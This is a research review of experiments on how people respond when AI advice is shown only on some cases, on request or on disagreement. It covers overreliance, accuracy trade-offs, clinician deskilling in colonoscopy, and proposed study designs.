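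Experts who had always received advice did not rush through the last recommendations, though we might also expect them to if they had become too tired to weigh them. On the last two tasks, they took 43 seconds on average to give a final answer after seeing the advice, compared with 40 seconds in the abstention group. Response times are a crude measure of effort, but these give no sign that the constant-advice group had stopped reading.

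### Where the explanations disagree

The table shows what each explanation seems to predict when advice becomes rarer. Some of these predictions are debatable, because none of the theories was designed for this situation.

| Explanation | Wrong advice | Time pressure | Novices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | People notice it more, and follow it more if they can't check it | The effect remains, because habituation is automatic | Same effect as for experts |
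| Perceived value | People follow it more | The effect grows, because help is worth more | Stronger effect, because they want advice more |
| Inference about quality | People follow it more, unless they know the selection is random | The effect remains or grows, because there is less time to check | Stronger effect, because they can't judge the advice themselves |
| Cognitive burden | People follow it less, because they have more energy to check it | The effect grows, because weighing advice is harder in a hurry | Little or no effect |

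The results so far don't match any row of the table. In the alien puzzles by Swaroop and colleagues, people without timers followed more poor advice when assistance was intermittent, which counts against cognitive burden. That effect disappeared under time pressure, which none of the four explanations predicts, though the evidence that it disappeared is shaky. In the finance experiment, only the experts became more accepting, which fits cognitive burden and counts against perceived value and inference. The two experiments may have picked up different effects. Fewer recommendations could spare confident people effort in one setting, while in another, people tired of working alone could welcome any help they get.

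An experiment could separate two of the four explanations from the other two by testing when the effect begins. Participants would answer questions with known answers, and researchers would tell them at the start whether advice would come on every case or on about one in four. Everyone would get the same recommendation on the first case. Habituation and burden take time to build up, so if either causes the effect, both groups should follow that first recommendation equally often. If perceived value or inference causes it, people expecting little advice should already follow the first recommendation more often.

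To test whether people infer that rarer advice is better or simply value it more, the researchers would tell some of the people expecting little advice that the AI picks cases at random, and others that it picks the cases where it is most confident. Each description would be true for the group that received it. If only the second group followed the first recommendation more, the cause would be an inference about quality. If both groups did, perceived value would be the more likely cause.

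If a difference appeared only later, the researchers could compare two changes to constant advice. In one group, the message would keep changing its appearance, as in the warning study, which should reduce habituation. In another, each recommendation would be one line instead of 200 words, which should reduce the burden. The change that kept acceptance from falling would suggest whether habituation or burden was the cause. The researchers could also place the same wrong recommendations at the same points in every group to see whether people were following more bad advice or just more advice.

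The first-case comparison would need a lot of people, because it uses only one decision from each. Detecting a rise in acceptance from 50% to 60% would take nearly 400 people per group. If the whole gap between Update and Random were present from the first recommendation, about 25 per group would be enough.

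## Are decisions better or worse when some cases get no advice?

However readily people follow occasional advice, they can't follow advice they never get. A fair test of partial presentation therefore counts every case, including those people decide alone:

overall accuracy = (share of cases with advice × accuracy with it) + (share without × accuracy without it)

If people do better on average with advice than without it, withholding some of it makes their decisions worse overall unless the withheld advice was harmful, they make better use of the advice they still get, or they get better at working alone.

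### What a mixture should score

In the alien puzzles, Swaroop and colleagues gave one point for the best medicine, half a point for a suboptimal one and nothing for a wrong one. The AI's own recommendations averaged 0.70 on this scale. In the mixed condition, about a third of the puzzles came with no advice, a third with AI-before and a third with AI-after. If people handled each kind of puzzle as the groups who saw only that kind did, the mixed group's score should be the average of the other three. For the second experiment without timers, that is

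(0.66 + 0.77 + 0.79) / 3 = 0.74.

| Average score | No AI | AI-before | AI-after | Mixed, predicted | Mixed, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, no timers | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Experiment 1, timers | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Experiment 2, no timers | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Experiment 2, timers | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.73 |

Without timers, the mixed groups scored almost exactly what the other groups' results predict. With timers, they scored lower than predicted in experiment 1 and higher in experiment 2. The difference in experiment 1 could easily be chance, but the one in experiment 2 is about two and a half times its standard error. Across the four rows, the differences nearly cancel out.

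A mixed group that matches the prediction still does worse than a group that always gets advice, because the prediction includes puzzles without advice. The mixed group scored lowest of the three AI conditions in every row. The difference was significant only in experiment 1 with timers, where the mixed group did worse than both the AI-before group (p = 0.044) and the AI-after group (p = 0.003).

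The surplus in experiment 2 seems to come from the puzzles without advice. Under time pressure, people in the mixed condition solved these more accurately than people who never had an AI. If they matched the constant groups on the puzzles with advice, they must have scored about 0.69 on those without it, compared with 0.51 in the No-AI group. They may have done better because they spent longer on each unaided puzzle, about 53 seconds judging by average response times, against 44 in the No-AI group. They could also have learned from the AI's explanations, which pointed out an intermediate symptom that is easy to miss.

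But the No-AI group had only about 20 people, and an unusually weak group would produce the same surplus. The same subtraction for experiment 1 with timers gives the mixed group an unaided score of 0.48, below the No-AI group's 0.59. These results give no consistent sign that intermittent help makes people better at the puzzles they solve alone.

It may seem odd that the scarcity effect left no mark on accuracy in experiment 2 without timers, where it seems to have raised overreliance on AI-before advice by about 23 percentage points. However, only a third of the mixed group's puzzles were AI-before, and the AI gave poor advice on 40% of those. The extra overreliance therefore affected about

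1/3 × 0.40 × 0.23 ≈ 3% of all puzzles.

Each of these lowered the score by half a point or a full point if the person would otherwise have found the best medicine, so the average score would fall by 0.015 to 0.03 points. That is no larger than the standard error of the mixed group's score. People who followed more bad advice may also have followed more good advice, which would have made the drop even harder to detect.

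Mixed presentation had a clearer effect on speed. With timers in experiment 2, people took 54 seconds per puzzle in the mixed condition and 41 seconds with constant AI-before. At those rates, people would earn about 16 points in a 20-minute shift with mixed presentation and 22 with constant AI-before. Without timers, the two groups were equally fast.

### Random cases or chosen ones

The alien experiments withheld advice at random, which is a poor way to run a real system. Noti and Chen compared random withholding with policies designed to choose the right cases for advice. They scored each estimate by its error, which is its distance from the outcome (1 if the defendant violated the terms of release, 0 otherwise). The quadratic score is 1 − error², and the linear score is 1 − error. If someone estimates a 30% risk for a defendant who commits no violation, the error is 0.3, so the quadratic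 score is 0.91 and the linear score is 0.70.

| Treatment | Cases with advice | Quadratic score | Linear score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Advice | 0% | 0.719 | 0.560 |
| Random | 25% | 0.755 | 0.578 |
| Update | 100% | 0.770 | 0.578 |
| Learned | 37% | 0.781 | 0.622 |
| Omniscient | 39% | 0.825 | 0.653 |
| Algorithm alone | – | about 0.80 | about 0.60 |

On the quadratic score, random advice on a quarter of cases brought about 70% of the gain from constant advice:

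(0.755 − 0.719) / (0.770 − 0.719) ≈ 0.7.

The figure is probably so high because people in Random responded more strongly to advice. They moved 77% of the way towards the algorithm's estimate on 25% of cases, an average of 19% per case. People in Update moved 32% of the way whenever the estimates differed. If the estimates also differed in about five cases in six there, the average is 27% per case, and 19 is about 70% of 27. The close match is partly luck, because accuracy doesn't rise in exact proportion to movement. Still, if people in Random had responded as weakly as people in Update, the same calculation would give them only 30% of the gain.

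The stronger response seems to have improved accuracy, whatever caused it, because the algorithm was better than the participants on average and people in Update ignored it too often. The same increase in influence would make decisions worse in a task where people already relied too heavily on a weak algorithm.

Random withholding still didn't beat constant advice, but the Learned policy did. One reason is that people who always get advice often get it when it can only make their prediction worse. Noti and Chen reanalysed the data from Green and Chen's Update treatment and found that people's first estimates were strictly more accurate than the algorithm's in 36% of cases. In 32% of those cases, or about one in nine of all predictions, seeing the algorithm's estimate led people to a worse final answer.

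The comparison between Learned and Random exaggerates the value of choosing cases well, because people in Learned also got more advice. If random advice kept raising the quadratic score at the rate it did between no advice and advice on 25% of cases, the score would reach about 0.772 with advice on 37% of cases. That would account for two thirds of Learned's lead over Random. Learned's lead over Update doesn't have this problem, because people in Update got far more advice, but the two groups also saw different screens.

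### Why the two scores disagree

People in Learned beat the algorithm on the linear score and lost to it on the quadratic score. This happens because the linear score rewards extreme answers. Suppose a defendant's true risk is 30%. Someone who gives an estimate *p* can expect a linear score of

0.3*p* + 0.7(1 − *p*) = 0.7 − 0.4*p*,

which is highest when *p* is 0. The best answer on the linear score is therefore 0% for anybody who is more likely than not to comply. The expected quadratic score is highest when *p* equals the true risk, so it rewards honest estimates. Green and Chen trained the algorithm to do well on the quadratic score, and its moderate estimates lose points on the linear one.

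People in Learned probably gained on the linear score because the policy mostly showed them estimates lower than their own. Their errors fit this explanation. Noti and Chen counted any estimate above 30% as high risk. For every 100 defendants, people in Learned wrongly labelled about ten fewer as high risk than people in Update did, but they missed about three more who went on to commit a violation. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad it is to detain someone needlessly compared with releasing someone who then misses court or gets arrested again.

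The scores also look less impressive when compared with giving the same answer for every defendant. In Noti and Chen's data, 32.6% of defendants committed a violation, so always answering "30%" would earn a quadratic score of about 0.780, almost the same as Learned and better than Update. Always answering "0%" would earn a linear score of 0.674, better than even Omniscient. Much of the benefit of advice may therefore have come from correcting people's tendency to overestimate risk, and not from helping them tell risky defendants from safe ones. But that can't explain all of the benefit, because Noti and Chen found a qualitatively similar pattern with a measure of how well people rank defendants by risk.

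### When the withheld advice was good

In the personal-finance experiment, every recommendation was sound, so withholding one could only lower accuracy on that task. Wolczynski and colleagues withheld advice on two of tasks 3 to 6, then gave everyone advice on the last two tasks.

| Good final answers | Constant advice | Abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, tasks 3–6 | 91% | 83% |
| Everyone, tasks 7–8 | 87% | 86% |
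| Self-rated experts, tasks 3–6 | 85% | 82% |
| Self-rated experts, tasks 7–8 | 78% | 87% |
| Everyone else, tasks 3–6 | 93% | 84% |
| Everyone else, tasks 7–8 | 90% | 85% |

The groups' first answers on tasks 3 to 6 were about equally good, at 72% with constant advice and 73% with abstention. Final answers were eight percentage points less accurate with abstention, or about one extra poor decision for every three people. The loss seems to come entirely from the tasks without advice. If people kept their first answers on those two tasks, they must have got about 93% right on the two with advice to average 83%.

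Once advice came back on every task, having gone without it earlier made almost no difference, on average, to how good people's decisions were. On tasks 3 to 6, the abstention group took 23 seconds to give a final answer, compared with 43 seconds in the constant-advice group, partly because they had less to read.

For self-rated experts, the later benefit may have offset the earlier loss. Over all six tasks, about 84% of their final answers were good with abstention and 83% with constant advice. For everyone else, about 84% were good with abstention and 92% with constant advice.

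The experts' nine-point advantage on the last two tasks is weaker evidence than it seems, because about six of those points were there before they saw any advice. Their first answers were already better in the abstention group (71% good, against 65%). Wolczynski and colleagues controlled for first answers and still found that abstention affected experts' final accuracy more favourably than other people's (p = 0.036). Looking only at poor first answers also allows for the difference. Experts corrected about 55% of theirs under abstention and 37% under constant advice, while everyone else corrected 63% under abstention and 74% under constant advice.

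### Learning from the algorithm or copying it

Somewhat worse decisions on cases without advice could be acceptable if those cases helped people maintain their own judgment. Noti and Chen looked for this effect in participants' first, unaided estimates.

| Treatment | First estimate at least as accurate as the algorithm's | Difference between people's and the algorithm's estimates |
|---|---|---|
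| No Advice | 52.5% | 0.92 |
| Random | 56.8% | 0.52 |
| Update | 58.0% | 0.32 |
| Learned | 62.5% | 0.47 |
| Omniscient | 60.6% | 0.41 |

The last column gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero if they are identical. People who saw the algorithm's estimate every time gave the answers most like the algorithm's. Random advice moved people's answers about two thirds as far toward the algorithm's with a quarter as much advice, so people can start imitating an algorithm without seeing its estimate every time.

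The middle column suggests that people learned most when the policy chose which cases got advice. This percentage rose between the first 25 defendants and the last 25 only in Learned and Omniscient. As it rose, the policies showed less advice, which Noti and Chen compare to training wheels. People in Random did no better than people in Update, so scarce advice alone doesn't seem to improve learning.

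However, copying the algorithm can raise that percentage too, because a first estimate equal to the algorithm's counts as "at least as accurate". Learning was weaker when first estimates were compared with the real outcomes, which is a stricter test. First estimates in Learned and Omniscient were better than in No Advice on both scores, but both scores consistently improved over time only in Omniscient, which no real system can copy.

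Estimates of 0% risk show most clearly what people may lose by imitating an algorithm. People without advice gave this answer 10.5% of the time. The algorithm never did, because the quadratic score heavily penalizes extreme estimates that turn out to be wrong. In Update, 0% made up only 2.2% of people's first estimates, compared with 11.0% in Learned. Noti and Chen found that people were more accurate than usual when they answered 0%, and argue that constant advice deprived participants of this strength.

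That conclusion depends on which score is used. People presumably answered 0% for the defendants who looked safest, and almost any low estimate scores well for them. If one of these defendants has a true risk of 10%, raising the answer from 0% to 10% lowers the expected linear score from 0.90 to 0.82 but raises the expected quadratic score from 0.90 to 0.91. On the quadratic score, which determined participants' pay, an answer of 0% does better than 10% only when the true risk is below 5%. People's answers in Update clearly became more like the algorithm's, but that did not necessarily make their judgment worse.

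### Working without AI after getting used to it

Participants in these experiments used an AI for less than half an hour, but doctors use one for months, and a study of colonoscopies suggests that their unaided work can suffer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish clinics that introduced an AI to mark possible polyps on the live video. The adenoma detection rate, a standard measure of quality, is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

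After the clinics introduced the AI, it was on some days and off on others, and the doctors couldn't choose which, so they worked under partial presentation. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the roughly three months before its introduction with those done on AI-free days afterwards. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies to 22.4% of 648 (95% confidence interval for the fall: 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). All 19 doctors were experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

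If AI causes such a fall, using it on only some patients could leave patients as a whole worse off. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. Suppose a clinic uses AI for a share *s* of its patients, and detection falls by 6.0 points for the rest. The overall change is then

8.1 × *s* − 6.0 × (1 − *s*),

which is positive only if *s* is above about 43%. Even this may be optimistic. If doctors in those trials were also using AI on other patients, their unaided detection could already have fallen, and the trials would then overstate the benefit of AI compared with never having introduced it.

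But the Polish study can't show that AI caused the fall, because it compares two periods and has no clinics that went without AI throughout. Patients in the later period were also slightly younger, which should lower detection, and more of them were men, which should raise it. The decline remained after adjusting for age and sex (odds ratio 0.69). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, notes that other trends over time or seasonal variation could still explain the decline.

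Workload is another possible explanation. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). Busier doctors may have found fewer adenomas with or without AI. A study could control for season and general trends by introducing AI at different clinics at different times and comparing them with clinics still waiting for it. Recording each doctor's daily caseload would help control for workload.

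Even if AI was responsible, "deskilling" may be the wrong word, because the doctors might have got used to a marker drawing their eyes to each polyp and searched less carefully without one. They had 28 years of experience on average, so losing much of their skill in three months would be surprising. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so the doctors may mainly have missed less serious growths, though there were too few advanced ones to be sure.

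A newer study found no significant decline in how often doctors detected a polyp of at least 5 mm. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI.

| Colonoscopies with a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
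|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI. Afterwards, their results were about the same as before they used it, once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients. But they were also gaining experience, which could have hidden some loss from relying on AI. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the Polish decline, to a rise of about two.

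Both studies could be right. The Norwegian measure excludes polyps under 5 mm, which may be the ones the Polish doctors missed. Also, the Norwegian doctors used AI for one long period and then stopped, whereas the Polish doctors kept switching between working with and without it. Doctors who expect to have AI again soon may have less reason to rebuild the habit of searching alone than doctors who know they won't.

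The effect could also depend on when people first use the AI. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who trained with AI support had better quality measures when they later worked independently than doctors who trained conventionally. The study included only six doctors, so the difference could just reflect who happened to be in each group.

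## Does advice shown only on request or on disagreement have the same effect?

Most experiments on the scarcity effect withheld advice at random. Many real tools instead give advice only when the user asks for it, or only when it contradicts the user's answer. This also makes advice rarer, but the cases with advice are no longer a random sample, so a stronger response to it could have causes other than scarcity.

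Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tested both arrangements in three preregistered experiments. Participants decided whether two photographs of men's faces showed the same person. The AI was a real face-recognition model that judged 92.5% of the pairs correctly. Participants knew it could be wrong but not how often, and they never learned whether their own answers were correct.

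### Asking for the AI's verdict

In the first experiment, 80 people each judged 160 pairs of faces. Half of the pairs used constant AI-before presentation, with the AI's verdict ("match" or "mismatch") shown beside the faces. For the other half, participants saw the verdict only if they pressed a key, which they did on 26.5% of those pairs. The table shows how often a typical participant's answer on a typical pair matched the AI's, estimated from the odds ratios that Kokje and colleagues published.

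| Answer matched the AI's | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict always shown | 96% | 31% |
| Person asked for the verdict | 97% | 38% |
| Person did not ask | 94% | 19% |

People followed the AI more when they had asked for its verdict. The increase was small but significant when the AI was right (p = 0.001). When it was wrong, the increase from 31% to 38% was not significant, but few decisions were involved. Assuming people asked equally often about the pairs the AI got wrong, they requested wrong advice only about 130 times in the whole experiment.

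People saw the verdict about a quarter as often and followed it more. This is consistent with a scarcity effect, but it could also happen without anybody becoming more receptive, if people ask for advice mainly when they are unsure. Suppose the AI disagrees with a person on 20 pairs. The person is unsure about ten of these and would accept the AI's answer on eight of them. They are sure about the other ten and would accept it on two. With constant advice, they accept 10 out of 20 answers, or 50%. If they ask for advice only when unsure, they accept 8 out of 10, or 80%. The acceptance rate rises by 30 percentage points, although the person makes fewer switches in total and would treat any given recommendation exactly as before.

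People seem to ask selectively. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), 200 people planned four events and could ask a generative AI for advice on each, which they did for 81% of events. People confident in their own planning asked less, and people confident in the AI asked more (p < 0.001 for both). So those who ask are probably already more willing to follow the advice.

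In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people requested AI advice substantially less often when money depended on their answers. Comparing people who ask rarely with people who ask often would therefore have the same problem as the correlation inside Noti and Chen's Random group, where people's own behaviour partly determined how much advice they saw.

In the second Munich experiment, people agreed with the AI less when they requested its similarity rating than when the rating appeared automatically. The 77 participants always saw the AI's verdict. The rating, a percentage showing how similar the AI had found the two faces, appeared automatically for half of the pairs and on request for the other half. People requested it on 12.6% of pairs. Kokje and colleagues infer that people asked for a verdict when they couldn't decide, and for a similarity rating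 when they already doubted the verdict. If so, how people respond to information they request depends on why they wanted it.

Letting people choose when to see the AI's verdict didn't significantly change overall accuracy in the first experiment (p = 0.26). Their accuracy was just over half a percentage point lower on the pairs the AI got right and about six points higher on the pairs it got wrong, though the second difference wasn't significant. Because the AI was right more than 12 times as often as it was wrong, the two differences nearly cancelled out. With a less accurate AI, the same changes in behaviour would have favoured advice on request.

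### Only when the AI disagrees

In the third experiment, 86 people judged 40 pairs without AI, 40 with the AI's verdict beside the faces, and 40 under a disagreement rule. Under this rule, they answered first and saw the verdict only if it contradicted them, then answered again. The researchers explained the rule and warned participants that a contradiction didn't necessarily mean they were wrong.

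Advice appeared on about 15% of pairs, less often than in Noti and Chen's Random treatment. People switched to the AI's answer 44% of the time. They accepted 59% of the correct advice and 16% of the wrong advice, so they were fairly good at telling the two apart. But people who switched to a correct answer were no more confident in it than people who ended up with a wrong one, so many seem to have accepted the advice without being convinced.

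Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice and showing it selectively can reduce overreliance, but that people then also use less of the correct advice. For the disagreement rule, their figures don't clearly support either claim. They counted overreliance in 0.9% of decisions under the rule and 2.1% with constant advice. The first figure leaves out another 1.9% of decisions in which the person's first answer matched the AI's wrong answer, because no advice appeared in those cases. People shown constant advice probably made the same mistakes unprompted, but the researchers counted those as overreliance. The experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed differ in how they count such cases.

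Comparing all final answers avoids this problem. The first column of the table shows the answers people gave under the disagreement rule before they saw any advice.

| | First answers | Verdict beside the faces | Verdict only on disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched the AI when it was right | 89.4% | 94.0% | 95.7% |
| Matched the AI when it was wrong | 25.6% | 28.3% | 37.6% |
| Correct overall | 88.3% | 92.3% | 93.2% |

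By this count, people agreed with the AI more under the disagreement rule, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Both differences were significant, but the difference in overall accuracy was not.

If the first column shows what people would have answered on their own, we can estimate how much the advice influenced them. Correct advice fixed about 43% of people's mistakes when it appeared beside the faces and 59% when it appeared as a contradiction of their answer. Wrong advice made about 4% of their correct answers wrong in the first case and 16% in the second. The estimates for wrong advice are uncertain because the AI was wrong on only nine of the 120 pairs.

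Rarer advice therefore had more influence here, as the scarcity effect would predict. But the AI's opinion was not really scarce, because participants could work out its verdict on every pair. There were only two possible answers, and participants knew they would see the verdict whenever it differed from theirs, so if nothing appeared, they could conclude that the AI agreed with them.

Another part of the procedure could have increased the advice's influence. Under the disagreement rule, people had to answer the same question again after seeing that the AI disagreed with them. With constant advice, they could glance at the verdict, or overlook it, and move on. Some people might also have changed their minds on a second look without any advice. A better comparison would show another group the AI's verdict after every first answer, including when it agreed, and ask for a final answer each time.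 Both groups would then have the same experience when the AI disagreed, and only the frequency of advice would differ.

### One more click

Advice also becomes rarer when it takes more effort to get. Collins, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions*, gave 100 Americans 60 multiple-choice questions on foreign policy, mathematics, computer science and biology. Everyone could press a button to see a language model's answer. For 53 of them, a second button appeared only on topics where they had beaten the model's expected score in a short warm-up quiz. A message told them so and asked whether they really wanted to see the answer. Of the 53, 49 had to click twice for mathematics, 42 for foreign policy, 12 for computer science and none for biology.

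People in this group looked at the model's answers significantly less often than the others, and their accuracy hardly changed. But they looked less often on all four topics, including biology, where nobody had to click twice. Collins and colleagues call this a spillover effect. They suggest that people who had read that the model was worse than them at mathematics assumed it was worse at biology too, or that the reminders made them more confident in general. In line with this, people in this group gave lower estimates of the model's accuracy on every topic and tended to give higher estimates of their own.

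People lost interest in the model's answers, even where access was as easy as before. Commodity theory, which holds that people value advice more when it is harder to get, predicts the opposite effect from the extra click. But the message gave participants a good reason to lose interest, so this isn't a fair test of the theory. Adding the click without the scores would show whether inconvenience alone changes how much people want advice. The experiment also can't show whether participants were more likely to follow the answers they did look at, because it didn't record what they would have said without them.

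Collins and colleagues built on the idea of cognitive forcing functions, such as the checklists and diagnostic time-outs that doctors use to interrupt snap judgments. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to AI advice. Its 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. Some saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to click, give their own answer or wait 30 seconds before seeing them.

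Analyzed as a single group, people who had to click, answer first or wait overrelied significantly less than those who saw the suggestion immediately, though they still followed some bad advice. But only the click could make advice rarer. People who answered first or waited still got a suggestion for every meal, so scarcity can't explain any drop in their overreliance. Kokje and colleagues point out that pooling the groups also makes it impossible to tell whether the click helped on its own.

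The designs that reduced overreliance most also got the worst ratings from users, which is another case of trust and reliance changing separately. People may also like an AI better when they don't have to keep asking it for help. In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (Luo, Caetano and colleagues, 2026), 66 people solved Rush Hour puzzles, which involve sliding cars around a small grid to free a red one. The AI helped either when they pressed a button or when a timer showed they had been idle for a length of time they had chosen in advance. Performance was similar, but people who used the timer thought more highly of the AI.

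### Showing the move or flagging the moment

An AI can also hold back part of its advice by telling people that a decision matters without telling them what to do. *Action vs. Attention Signals for Human-AI Collaboration* (Poulidis, Ge and colleagues, 2025) tested this with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, including 36 with official master titles. In some games, the AI revealed the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it flagged the same kinds of moments as important but didn't suggest a move. Players also played some games without help.

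Revealing the move helped more in the moment than a flag did. On the following moves, players who had just seen the answer made more mistakes and took longer to decide, while players who had seen only a flag played better. Both kinds of help produced better results than no help, so the later mistakes didn't cancel out the benefit of a revealed move. Strong players got more than 70% of that benefit from a flag alone, while weaker players more often needed to see the move.

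The experiment doesn't test the scarcity effect, because nobody got advice on every move. It does show that the content of advice can affect what happens between pieces of advice, even when the timing is similar. Poulidis and colleagues think that being shown moves made players try less hard and left them unprepared for what came next. INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* quotes one player who said, "I got lazy and just trusted the (action) signals without calculating."

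The later mistakes may also occur because the best move often begins a plan, and a player who didn't find the move may not see the plan either. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) describes a method for choosing when to help chess players. The method tended to intervene for weaker players when the opponent's king was exposed, but not for stronger ones, possibly because strong players already know how to finish the attack. A revealed move could lead a weaker player into such a position without showing them how to continue. To separate the two explanations, researchers could show some players the intended follow-up along with the move. If these players still made more mistakes once the game had moved beyond that follow-up, reduced effort would be the more likely cause.

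Another chess experiment shows that advice on request doesn't necessarily stay rare. INSEAD Knowledge's *How On-Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* describes a 12-week trial with more than 200 students. *AI-Enabled Chess Training* explains that everyone got automatic alerts that flagged important positions without giving away the move. The control group got only these alerts, while the other group also had a button that revealed the best move. Students with the button pressed it about five times per game in the first week and 11 times by the last, even though they recognised they were relying on it too much.

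Students with the button improved by 30% over the 12 weeks, and those without it by 64%. This may be partly because students with the button played 24% fewer training games. If improvement is proportional to practice, that alone would reduce 64% to about 49%, so they probably also learned less from each game. The comparison doesn't show that choosing when to get help is harmful in itself, because the students with the button also got more help. A third group that received the same number of revealed moves, at times chosen by the computer, could help separate the two effects.

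### Ten minutes at the controls

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, found that gaps in assistance made people better at noticing its failures. If gaps made people rely on assistance more, they should have made people worse at this. Participants spent three 30-minute sessions in a flight simulation, steering and managing fuel while an automated system looked after the engines. They also had to notice when the automation failed, and all the groups were bad at this for the first 40 minutes.

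Then, in the middle of the second session, one group took over the engine task for ten minutes. In a second group, only people who had been monitoring poorly took it over. Other participants kept the automation throughout. When the automation came back, both groups that used manual control caught significantly more of its failures.

The result is hard to reconcile with the alien puzzles, where people who sometimes worked without AI followed more of its poor advice, although monitoring an engine system is different from deciding whether to accept a recommendation. Another difference is that the simulator participants had ten uninterrupted minutes of manual work. That may have been long enough to remind them what normal engine readings look like and make them more alert to unusual ones. In the puzzles, cases without advice came up one at a time and at random, so people may have experienced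 them as interruptions. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same number of unaided puzzles, in one block for one group and scattered through the session for the other, and comparing how much bad advice each group followed.

### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement between these studies and the scarcity effect comes from who controls the timing. Advice that people can request at any time isn't scarce, even if they rarely request it. They also request it in the cases where they most want help, which raises the acceptance rate without changing how they value the advice. When advice is withheld at random, people can't request it or choose which cases it covers.

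The effect of answering before seeing the advice is less clear. People answered first in Noti and Chen's experiment and under the Munich disagreement rule, and in both they gave more weight to rarer advice. They also answered first on the AI-after puzzles, where Swaroop and colleagues found no scarcity effect. However, judging a face or a defendant's risk is quicker than solving a puzzle and leaves people less able to check the AI's answer. Either difference could explain the contrasting results.

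The AI also withheld advice for different reasons in different studies. In Noti and Chen's Random treatment, it did so mostly by chance, and in the Munich experiment, it did so when it agreed with the participant. Collins and colleagues in effect told people that the AI was worse than they were, and its answers became less attractive even on topics where it wasn't worse. In the finance experiment, Wolczynski and colleagues avoided tying silence to a specific rule, such as the AI being uncertain, because people might have reacted to that rule rather than to getting advice only sometimes. That concern applies to most of the other studies, so silence may not have a single effect.

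Refusing a request could have yet another effect, because the user has just shown that they want help. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, refusals annoyed people without lowering their opinion of the AI, but this can't show whether people follow the next answer more readily after a refusal. The finance experiment can't show this either, because its participants never asked for the advice they didn't get.

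An experiment could separate wanting advice from getting it. After each first answer, participants would say whether they wanted to see the AI's recommendation. The computer would grant 90% of requests in one group and 30% in another, and sometimes show advice to people who hadn't asked. Comparing requested with unrequested advice would show how much more people follow advice they want. Comparing requested advice between the two groups would show the effect of scarcity, except that people who expect to be refused might ask only when they most need help. At the end, everyone would therefore see advice on the same cases, so that researchers could compare the groups' reliance without participants choosing which cases to get help with.

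## Can a system learn when, and from whom, to withhold advice?

A system can learn from past decisions when its advice helps and withhold it the rest of the time, instead of leaving gaps in advice to chance or to the user. The scarcity effect matters to such a system because the system controls how rare its advice is.

Suppose that, on the cases where advice appears, a person working alone would be right with probability *h* and the AI is right with probability *a*. If the person adopts the AI's answer at rate *r*, whether or not it is right, their accuracy on those cases is

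(1 − *r*) × *h* + *r* × *a* = *h* + *r*(*a* − *h*).

Take a person who is right 65% of the time, and suppose that rarer advice raises their adoption rate by 20 percentage points.

| AI's accuracy on the cases it advises on | Change in the person's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 90% | +5 points |
| 70% | +1 point |
| 50% | −3 points |

The extra reliance increases both the benefit of the policy's good choices and the harm from its bad ones. It doesn't turn a good choice into a bad one, because *r*(*a* − *h*) is positive for any positive *r* whenever the AI is more accurate than the person.

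But if showing more advice lowers *r*, a slightly helpful recommendation can reduce overall accuracy by making the person less likely to adopt the others. Suppose the AI is 90% accurate on half of the cases and 70% accurate on the rest, and the person adopts 30% of its answers when advice is constant. Always showing advice gives 69.5% accuracy. Showing it only on the cases where the AI is 90% accurate gives 68.8% if adoption stays at 30%, but 71.3% if adoption rises to 50%. Withholding the less accurate advice is better here if adoption rises above 36%.

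A system trained only on records of constant advice would miss this. It would apply a 30% adoption rate to every policy, predict 68.8% for the selective policy and reject it. A system trained on records of rare advice could make the opposite mistake. It would apply a 50% adoption rate, predict 72.5% for constant advice, switch to it and get 69.5%.

Noti and Chen's Learned policy avoids part of the problem because it predicts only whether the algorithm will be more accurate than the person, which doesn't depend on how people respond to advice. Other methods learn from people's responses, so they depend on those responses staying the same when the frequency of advice changes.

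### Planting mistakes to find overreliers

In the alien-puzzle experiments, some people overrelied on the AI throughout a session. To identify them quickly, Swaroop and colleagues used probe questions, puzzles on which the AI was set to recommend a wrong medicine. In their first 2025 experiment, 147 people worked for 20 minutes. During the first ten minutes, they had mixed presentation, and every fourth puzzle, starting with the third, was a probe.

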